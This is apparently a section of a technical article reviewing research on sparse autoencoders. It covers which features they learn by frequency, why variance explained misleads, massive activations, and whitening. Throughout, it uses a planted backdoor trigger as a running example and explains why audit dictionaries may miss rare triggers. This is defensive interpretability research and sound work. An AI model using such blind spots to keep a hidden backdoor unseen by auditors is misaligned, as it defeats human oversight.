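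The inequality between $p\,a^2$ and $\text{FVU}\times V$ holds for any SAE, however it was trained, so the objection does not affect it. The objection does bear on the claim that dictionaries leave out the rarest features in practice, which can be tested. If the ranking by $p(a^2-\lambda)$ is roughly right, then among features of similar magnitude, rarer ones should be less likely to have a latent, and the frequency below which features tend to lack one should be lower in wider dictionaries.

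## Which features a dictionary learns, by frequency and size

Both predictions agree with what Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had already observed in Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance and had, on average, fewer than 300 latents active per token.

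### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues followed three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents most active on the final token.
2. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each of those latents fires on.
3. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

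The standard was fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman barely passed. A dictionary could also fail because the right latent ranked sixth, or because Sonnet explained it badly, so the test probably misses some latents.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest SAE the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model's answers are strong evidence that it contained information about the missing boroughs, but they don't prove that it had a separate direction for each one at the layer the SAE was trained on.

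The researchers then compared coverage with frequency for four families of concepts: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each family had 100 to 200 members, all with single-word names that have few other meanings. To estimate frequency, they searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for each name with a space on either side. This count is crude because it includes "lead" the verb along with lead the metal, and it misses any name followed by a comma. Even so, elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. In all four families, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

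In each of the three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves of this chance against frequency nearly coincided, forming an S-shape on a logarithmic scale.

| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
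|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this relates to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a population is about $1/n$ as common as the first. If the most common feature is present on nearly every token, the millionth would be present on about one token in a million. A dictionary that learned features in order of frequency would then stop at features with a frequency of roughly one over its number of latents.

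By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents before one was likely to represent it specifically. If 65% of latents were again dead, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. Dead latents may be avoidable, since a far smaller share were dead in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE. Training data is a harder constraint. If an SAE needs a fixed number of occurrences of a feature to learn it, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

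The trigger in the running example occurs once per million tokens, so under the rule a dictionary needs about a million alive latents to have an even chance of learning it. The smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries has that many. In the largest, the trigger would be about 12 times as frequent as the threshold and would probably have a latent. The widest residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 are about the size of the smallest Sonnet dictionary, so the odds there would be about even at best. In the narrowest, the trigger would be some 60 times too rare. These estimates are rough because the rule was found at one layer of one model, for the names of ordinary things, and the trigger is a string that someone planted.

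It also matters whether frequency is measured in the model's training text or the SAE's. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own, so they could not tell which frequency determined coverage. With a backdoor, the two could differ enormously. An attacker might expose the model to the trigger thousands of times during fine-tuning, while the SAE's training text, taken from the web, might not contain it once. If coverage depends on the SAE's text, widening the dictionary would not help.

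Some safety-relevant concepts are common enough for a dictionary to learn them under this rule. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, and security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, all of which people often write about. They warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, since knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a latent that fires on discussions of backdoors would not be evidence that the dictionary has a latent for a particular backdoor's trigger.

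The comparison uses only frequency, so it doesn't test the role of magnitude in the ranking by $p(a^2-\lambda)$. Coverage rises gradually, whereas it would jump from none to complete at the threshold if frequency alone decided which concepts are learned. Differences in magnitude between concepts may be one reason.

### Where the extra latents go

The rule suggests that twice as many alive latents would reach concepts half as common. Templeton and colleagues found that the extra latents in their larger SAEs represented both new concepts and concepts the smaller SAEs already had. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. The smallest SAE's single "San Francisco" latent split into two in the 4-million-latent SAE and eleven in the 34-million-latent one.

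Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocating a fixed budget. Suppose feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss that remains on that feature when it is present. The best SAE with $N$ latents then solves

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\; \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A second latent doesn't improve the reconstruction of a feature that is a single direction, but adding latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a curved, multi-dimensional feature.

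To see how bad this could get, they assume that the frequency of the $i$th feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{\,(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the share of the dictionary that goes to new features shrinks towards zero. One multi-dimensional feature can be enough to cause trouble. In the simulation described earlier, where 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, about 97 million of the latents went to the single most common feature.

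The exponents for real models are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing frequencies of latents in the earlier Gemma Scope SAEs, though this assumes that latents and features match one to one. They measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only five times as many features. But when the points on the toy manifolds also varied in distance from the origin, the plateau came after about two latents per dimension, and curved features of that kind would take very few latents from rare ones. They also looked for crowding in the Gemma Scope SAEs and did not find many latents pointing in nearly the same direction.

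Evidence from a larger model is less reassuring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts in Llama 3.1 8B whose values vary smoothly, such as years, temperatures and colours. They trained SAEs of five designs and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how well they reconstructed the concept's curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied. In most SAEs, some latents responded to a year's final digit and others to its decade.

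So real SAEs use more latents for such concepts than a compact solution would need. If this excess kept growing as dictionaries widened, it would leave too few latents for rare features. The experiment does not establish whether it does, because it tested SAEs of only two widths, one twice the other.

Frequency seems to affect how likely an SAE is to learn a feature, but chance also plays a part. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Even across nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one, and many of these fired more often than the latents that all the runs shared. If an SAE lacks a latent for some concept, a second run with the same settings might well have one.

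### A test with known features

Templeton and colleagues had to use human concepts as a stand-in for the model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying magnitudes. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible in principle.

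They tested four designs: TopK and JumpReLU (both covered in the first section), BatchTopK, and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, and each must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

The recovery score for each true feature is the cosine of the angle between it and the latent closest to it in direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A cosine above 0.8 counted as a match.

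In the long-tailed version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Each design recovered almost exclusively the most common features, although Matryoshka missed a few of these and recovered some moderately common ones instead.

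**An auditor who saw only the variance explained could not have distinguished a dictionary with 43% of the features from one with 8%.** In this distribution, the rarest half of the features hold only about 0.7% of the total variance. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43%, the features it missed would hold about 1.4%, so they could account for very little of the 29% of variance that it failed to explain. Most of that error must come from choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values, which is easy to do when 3,200 directions share 100 dimensions.

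The most common 8% of features hold only about 55% of the variance, so the other SAE designs got part of their 71% from latents that matched no true feature. Their dictionaries reconstructed activations well but were not a list of the features in them.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which every feature had the same frequency, 1 in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK matched only 3 of 3,200. Rarity cannot explain this, because no feature was rarer than any other, and the dictionaries had enough latents for every feature. This is worse for auditors than the width argument implied, since a dictionary with room for every feature may still fail to find them. It also means that the long-tailed result does not isolate the effect of frequency, because three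 of the designs were also failing for some other reason.

### How far to trust the artificial data

The choice of a 0.8 cutoff affects the headline figures. A latent at a cosine of 0.8 can reproduce at most 64% of a feature's squared magnitude by itself. One at 0.75 can reproduce 56%, which is only slightly worse, but it counts as a failure. A much lower cutoff would be meaningless, because with 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a feature would have a cosine of about 0.35 by chance. A cutoff around 0.8 seems reasonable, and a small change to it seems unlikely to turn 3 matches into thousands.

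The crowding is a more serious concern. By the same calculation, each true feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where that cosine is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If they are right, Korznikov and colleagues used a much more crowded space than a real model would have. Their features were also independent of each other, unlike real ones. They argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but less crowding could make it easier.

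Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added correlations between features and a hierarchy in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect dictionaries for real models always to have fewer latents than there are features. (Chanin, in the later audit of SAE benchmarks, assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.) Here too, better reconstruction did not mean better feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite explaining variance poorly. SAEs that used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features badly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

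A researcher who chose the design with the lowest error would have chosen one of the worst for recovery. This is stronger evidence against relying on the score than if the score were merely insensitive to recovery. However, the result provides little evidence about extremely rare features, because the rarest features in this benchmark were set to occur in one sample in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as the trigger.

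When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature magnitudes in the benchmark more variable, the latents' directions matched the true features better, but the latents became worse at detecting when those features were present. Weak occurrences were hard to distinguish from interference. This suggests that a dictionary can have a latent for a feature and still miss the feature when it is faint.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this benchmark and again found TopK the best of their four designs. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it better at recovery than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. These results may not conflict, because the two groups used different training settings and slightly different recovery scores. Even so, the tests are a poor basis for predicting what share of features an SAE of a given design will find in a real model. TopK's advantage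 did not carry over to real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it was probably an artefact of their simplified setup. The failures of the other designs could be partly an artefact too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend artificial data as a lower bound. They argue that SAEs assume features are linear directions, so SAEs that fail on data where this is true by construction are unlikely to succeed on data where it may not be. This seems right about the linearity assumption, but a test can still be unrealistically hard in other ways. The results support a more modest conclusion that matters for interpreting scores, which is that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still lack most of the features. This has now happened in two quite different artificial settings.

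### Partly random dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether something similar could happen in a language model by comparing ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the rest. In the third, they started with a random decoder and let each direction move during training, but kept its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above.

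The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately a classifier detects a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single latent. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing is the SAEBench test that tries to make the model place Paris in Japan.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
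| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model describe what each latent responds to, then tested how well each description predicted when its latent fired. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on this test, and the SAE with the nearly random decoder averaged 0.88.

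Korznikov and colleagues say that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones, which is too strong. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs per condition, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Variance explained was therefore the most reliable of these measures for telling a trained dictionary from a handicapped one, but a single value is hard to interpret. Without the trained SAE for comparison, 78.5% would look respectable, and it is close to the 81% quoted in the first section for an ordinary SAE on a Qwen model.

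The nearly random decoder can also be partly learned. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees from its starting position, so up to 36% of its squared length can lie along something learned. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. That rules out a match by the 0.8 standard, but a latent could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the variance explained fell to 69.1%, while scores for probing and causal editing fell only slightly.

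Probing and the description test both depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good scores on these tests don't show how well a random dictionary would do. Freezing the encoder is a fairer control. It lowered both scores, but the probing score stayed well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random latents a few will happen to track any broad concept. Chance is much less likely to produce a latent that fires only on one rare string.

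*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar result for language models with random weights. SAEs trained on these models often had reconstruction and description scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real language models. By contrast, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used image models and pictures with labelled concepts, scores based on matching latents to the labels dropped sharply when untrained SAEs replaced trained ones. However, an untrained SAE is easier to detect than a partly trained one, and the method needs labels for each concept it checks.

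Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports only that criticism. It shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well when few or none of its latents point closely along the model's features, but not that ordinary SAEs fail this way. Templeton and colleagues' results for hundreds of elements, cities, animals and foods suggest that they don't, at least for common concepts.

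### When a concept has no latent of its own

All the coverage results so far count latents, but a dictionary can capture information about a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York state. The 40% of London boroughs without latents might be recoverable in the same way. Their test can't show whether they are, because it checks only for a single latent with the right explanation, not for what the reconstruction contains.

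This is a good reason not to equate 60% coverage with a loss of 40% of the model's knowledge. How much it helps an auditor depends on whether the rare concept is made of common parts. A borough is a place, in London, perhaps south of the river, and a dictionary will have latents for all of these. A backdoor trigger may have no such parts, and the one in the running example has none by construction. A trigger string can be arbitrary, and the model only has to relate it to the behaviour it sets off.

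Even when several latents jointly carry a concept, someone has to know which combination to look for. A researcher who has examples of the concept can train a classifier on all the latents, or directly on the activations. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, classifiers trained on the activations detected common features better than the best SAE's latents did, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97 against 0.88. An auditor who has no examples and is browsing a dictionary for anything suspicious depends on the concept having its own latent.

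## Why variance explained is a poor measure of importance

Even a direction that is present on most tokens can barely affect a reconstruction score, because FVU divides by the total variance of the activations, and a single other direction may hold nearly all of that variance. In the running example, the total is 100. Suppose the same activations had one more direction, with a variance of 89,000. The original variance would then make up about 0.1% of the total. A dictionary that reconstructed the new direction perfectly could leave a third of the original variance unexplained and still explain 99.96% of the total.

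Delisle and Tan found almost exactly these proportions in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Massive activations and the first principal component

Massive activations are unusually large values in a few entries of a transformer's activations, at a few token positions. Early layers write them into the residual stream, and they depend very little on what the text says. Their known function is to create attention sinks, which are tokens that later layers attend to heavily regardless of their content.

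The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most around their mean. Tokens with massive activations lie very far from all the others, in nearly the same direction as one another, so PC1 essentially points from one group to the other. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

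Tokens with very large activations dominate the variance, though they made up only 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A direction's weight in the score is its frequency times its squared magnitude, and these magnitudes are large enough to outweigh the tokens' rarity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect comes mostly from the first token of each text, and excluding that token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The same exclusion still leaves PC1's share at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

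### How one direction hides the error in the others

Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the total variance $V$. The SAE error has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way, into $w_1V$ along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ outside it, which Delisle and Tan call the content variance. Each part of the mean squared error equals its own FVU times its own variance. Adding the two and dividing by $V$ gives

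$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 very well. In these experiments the error along it was less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is negligible and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890, so an FVU of 0.00037 corresponds to a content FVU of 0.33. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model measured.

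The table shows selected results. All the dictionaries are TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, and Delisle and Tan trained them on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content variance unexplained | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890 times |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 times |
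| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 times |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 times |

The dictionary with the best score leaves the most content unexplained. Gemma-2-9B's dictionary has the worst score in the table but explains more of the content than those for Qwen, Llama or Pythia-1.4B. Comparing variance explained across models is therefore close to meaningless here. Comparing two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model is safer if both reconstruct PC1 well, because the factor depends only on the activations and so is the same for both.

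The problem is small at some layers. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, giving a factor of 1.12. The problem is also small for many released dictionaries because of how their makers prepared the activations. The median factor was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. OpenAI rescales each activation before encoding it, and for one of its dictionaries the factor was 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. The median was higher for Gemma Scope 2, at 2.1, and for Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, at 99 on unfiltered text. But Qwen Scope's makers had removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan also removed the most extreme 0.8%, the factor fell to about 1.03 at early and middle layers.

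The higher the reported variance explained, the more misleading it can be in this way. If a dictionary does at least as well as the mean activation outside PC1, its content FVU is at most 1, so the reported FVU understates it by a factor of at most one divided by the reported FVU. That limit is 5 for a dictionary that explains 80% of the variance and 1,000 for one that explains 99.9%, so the higher score deserves more suspicion.

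### Why the most important latents recur least

Instead of using variance explained, an auditor might rank latents by their effect on the model's predictions. One common method is ablation, which involves setting a single latent to zero in the reconstruction, feeding the result back to the model, and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Delisle and Tan ranked latents this way and checked whether the top 50 reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. They counted a latent as reappearing if its cosine similarity with some latent in the new dictionary was at least 0.7.

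In five of the models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, on average, whereas only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had none. One would expect important latents to recur more than others, since the model should determine their directions more firmly. The two Gemma models, which had the least dominant PC1, fit this expectation, with 87% and 92% of their top latents recurring.

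The explanation is that a sparse code can build PC1 in endlessly many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and $a$ the amount of PC1 on some token. Two latents tilted away from $v$ by the same angle $\theta$, on opposite sides, reproduce it exactly:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}(\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}(\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u) = a\,v$$

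The sideways parts of the tilted latents cancel. Any tilt angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and any sideways direction $u$ works, because a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but does not penalize large values. Each run therefore learns a different set of tilted latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its alive latents.

The same algebra explains why the tiles seem important. With $\theta$ at 80 degrees, removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of about $8.3a^2$, nearly all of it sideways, whereas removing both leaves only $a^2$. Removing just one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which pushes the activation to a value the model never produced. Delisle and Tan's measurements support this account. When they removed only the sideways part of each top latent, leaving PC1 intact, they still got 88–100% of the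 damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Results with a small penalty on the size of the latents' values also support this. The tilted pair needs values that sum to $a/\cos\theta$, while a single latent along $v$ needs only $a$, so the penalty favours latents close to PC1. On GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of recurring top latents from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. For ReLU SAEs, which have such a penalty by design, the share was 95–100% in every model.

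The failure depends partly on the ablation method. Replacing a latent's value with another of its nonzero values, instead of zero, raised recurrence to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The failure is also confined to the top of the ranking, but that is where people look. When Delisle and Tan used five of the top 50 latents to flip a sentence's verb between singular and plural, they succeeded 0% of the time in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they dropped latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, success rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

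More generally, good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether different training runs will learn the same directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when training compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions learned by different runs agree barely more than those of random dictionaries.

### Taking PC1 out and putting it back

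Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they feed a reconstruction to the model, they add the original component back, so the model keeps its attention sinks.

With bypass, 73–99.5% of the top latents recurred in every affected model, compared with 4–39.5% without it. Content error fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other affected models. Qwen improved most, probably because its dictionary had wasted the most capacity. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions aligned with PC1. In Qwen, it also used about 27 latents for these directions on each ordinary token.

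The bypass dictionary for Qwen still left 22% of the content variance unexplained, and those for the other models left between 11% and 28%. Across whole dictionaries, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. The new dictionaries also did not make concepts easier to detect. On four text-classification tasks, the average accuracy of classifiers that used 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point.

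Content FVU is still an average weighted by variance, but over fewer directions. In the running example, omitting the trigger would add about $3\times10^{-10}$ to the FVU when the extra direction of variance 89,000 is included. Excluding that direction brings the increase back to the earlier figure of $2.5\times10^{-7}$, which is still too small to notice.

### Equal use, unequal variance

Ordinary features can also differ greatly in variance when the network uses them equally, so removing massive activations as outliers would not fully solve the problem. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this difference in variance in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to predict several properties of an input, each through its own output, so that every property played the same role in the task.

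In the basic experiment, a small network took 32 binary values as input. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both, with perfect accuracy on data it had not seen. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these results for neuroscientists, reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the hard one about 5%.

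Two causes seem to explain most of the gap in variance between easy and hard properties. Networks learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still took up more variance. A network can also compute a hard property through several different intermediate steps, which spreads the variance over patterns that a simple regression on the final answer misses. The gap disappeared once they counted all those patterns and also trained the hard property first.

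Properties present in 10% of training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because an on-off property present 10% of the time has only 36% of the variance of one present half the time at the same strength. The bias towards easy properties appeared in transformers and image networks as well, but not always. In one type of image network, shape explained more variance than colour, although the network had learned colour first.

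To test whether these directions affected the network's answers, the researchers took the difference between its average activations with and without a property, then added or subtracted that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that property on every test item, and changed its answer about the other property only when the push was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller push than the easy one. Intervening on a direction that explains little variance can therefore be very effective, because the parts of the network that read it have learned to respond to small differences.

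Methods that keep only the largest directions lose such a property early. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy properties moved the hard one to even lower-ranked components.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have the same bias, since their squared-error loss also favours high-variance directions. They did not test this by training SAEs, and an SAE would probably have captured the direction with 5% of the variance, since that share is 200,000 times the trigger's in the running example. The experiment is better evidence about importance than about coverage, because it shows that a model can use two directions equally despite a tenfold difference in their variance.

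### Dictionaries that score worse and detect concepts better

If variance is a poor guide to importance, one could whiten the activations before training so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening subtracts the mean, expresses each activation in terms of its principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compares SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is again for a single latent.

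| SAE type | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| ReLU, whitened | 0.772 | 0.812 |
| TopK | 0.837 | 0.754 |
| TopK, whitened | 0.794 | 0.809 |

Whitening lowered variance explained by about 5% and raised probing accuracy by about 7%. ReLU SAEs also did better on a test of whether deleting latents can remove a spurious link, such as one between gender and profession. TopK SAEs did not improve significantly on that test.

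The reason for the gain is less clear than the gain itself. Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so high-variance directions still counted for more in that loss. Whitening instead changed the encoder's input and, in ReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty. They argue that whitening makes the training problem better conditioned, but demonstrate this only in two dimensions. They also warn that some of the directions it enlarges may be noise, and that the dictionary then wastes latents on them.

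When Delisle and Tan applied a version of whitening to Qwen-2.5-7B, total FVU rose to 2.4 times its previous value, while content error fell by 39%. Anyone who chose by variance explained would have rejected the dictionary that reconstructed the content better. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed content error by less than 2%, so the large benefit seems specific to models with a very dominant PC1.

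Two SAEs can explain the same share of variance and still differ in quality. Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a sublayer, so the activation's original length has little effect on what follows. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped the directions of random pairs of activations in Qwen3-8B and found that this changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. An ordinary SAE encoder nonetheless gives higher values to longer activations. When they replaced its scoring rule with one based mainly on the angle between the activation and the latent, variance explained stayed at 77%, but single-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.667 to 0.813. The ordinary SAE did better on only one of the eight tasks, sentiment, by 3.5 points, perhaps because length carries some information about sentiment.

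Whitening helps more with faint directions than with rare ones. Suppose the activations in the running example have 1,000 dimensions, so the average direction has a variance of 0.1, and other features leave a variance of 0.01 along the trigger's direction. Computing FVU in the whitened space would raise that direction's weight from 0.01% to 0.1%. A faint feature present on half of all tokens would benefit from the full increase. Omitting the trigger would add ten times as much error as before, but that is still only 0.00025% of the total variance.

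### When variance is a fair guess

It is reasonable to look first at the directions that explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the easy properties that dominate a network's representations play a causal role in its behavior. Variance can also affect which properties are used later. When they trained new classifiers on a network's internal representations, and an easy and a harder property were equally and highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A fine-tuned model might likewise come to rely on whatever it already represented strongly.

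Ignoring variance would be worse than trusting it. The two-property network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last layer must be irrelevant to the output. Most low-variance directions in that layer are noise, and an auditor who treated every direction equally would spend nearly all the available time on them.

PC1 is important by one test, in which Delisle and Tan replaced parts of the activation with fixed values and measured the model's prediction loss (lower is better).

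| Model | Unedited | PC1 set to its mean | PC1 set to its mean at that position | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Removing PC1 is disastrous for Qwen-2.5-7B and harmful to the other three models, while removing a random direction hardly matters. But in three of the four models, setting PC1 to its usual value for the token's position restores the loss almost completely. Those models depend on PC1 being present, but it carries almost no information about the particular text. On the four text-classification tasks, removing PC1 from the full activation left classifier accuracy unchanged in every model, at about 86% for Qwen, and PC1 alone gave 39%, close to guessing.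 Variance is an even worse guide to the importance of the second principal component (PC2), since removing it made no difference to Qwen and slightly improved Gemma-2-9B.

These edits suggest a way to tell a faint but useful direction from noise. A researcher could remove the direction on tokens where it is present and compare the effect with removing random directions of the same size, then add it to tokens where it is absent, at a strength the model produces. If the model uses the direction, both edits should change a specific behaviour and leave unrelated behaviour alone, as they did for the hard property's direction. A noise direction should have no more effect than the random ones. Setting the direction to its typical value for the position, as Delisle and Tan did, would also distinguish a component that carries information from one that the model only needs to be present.

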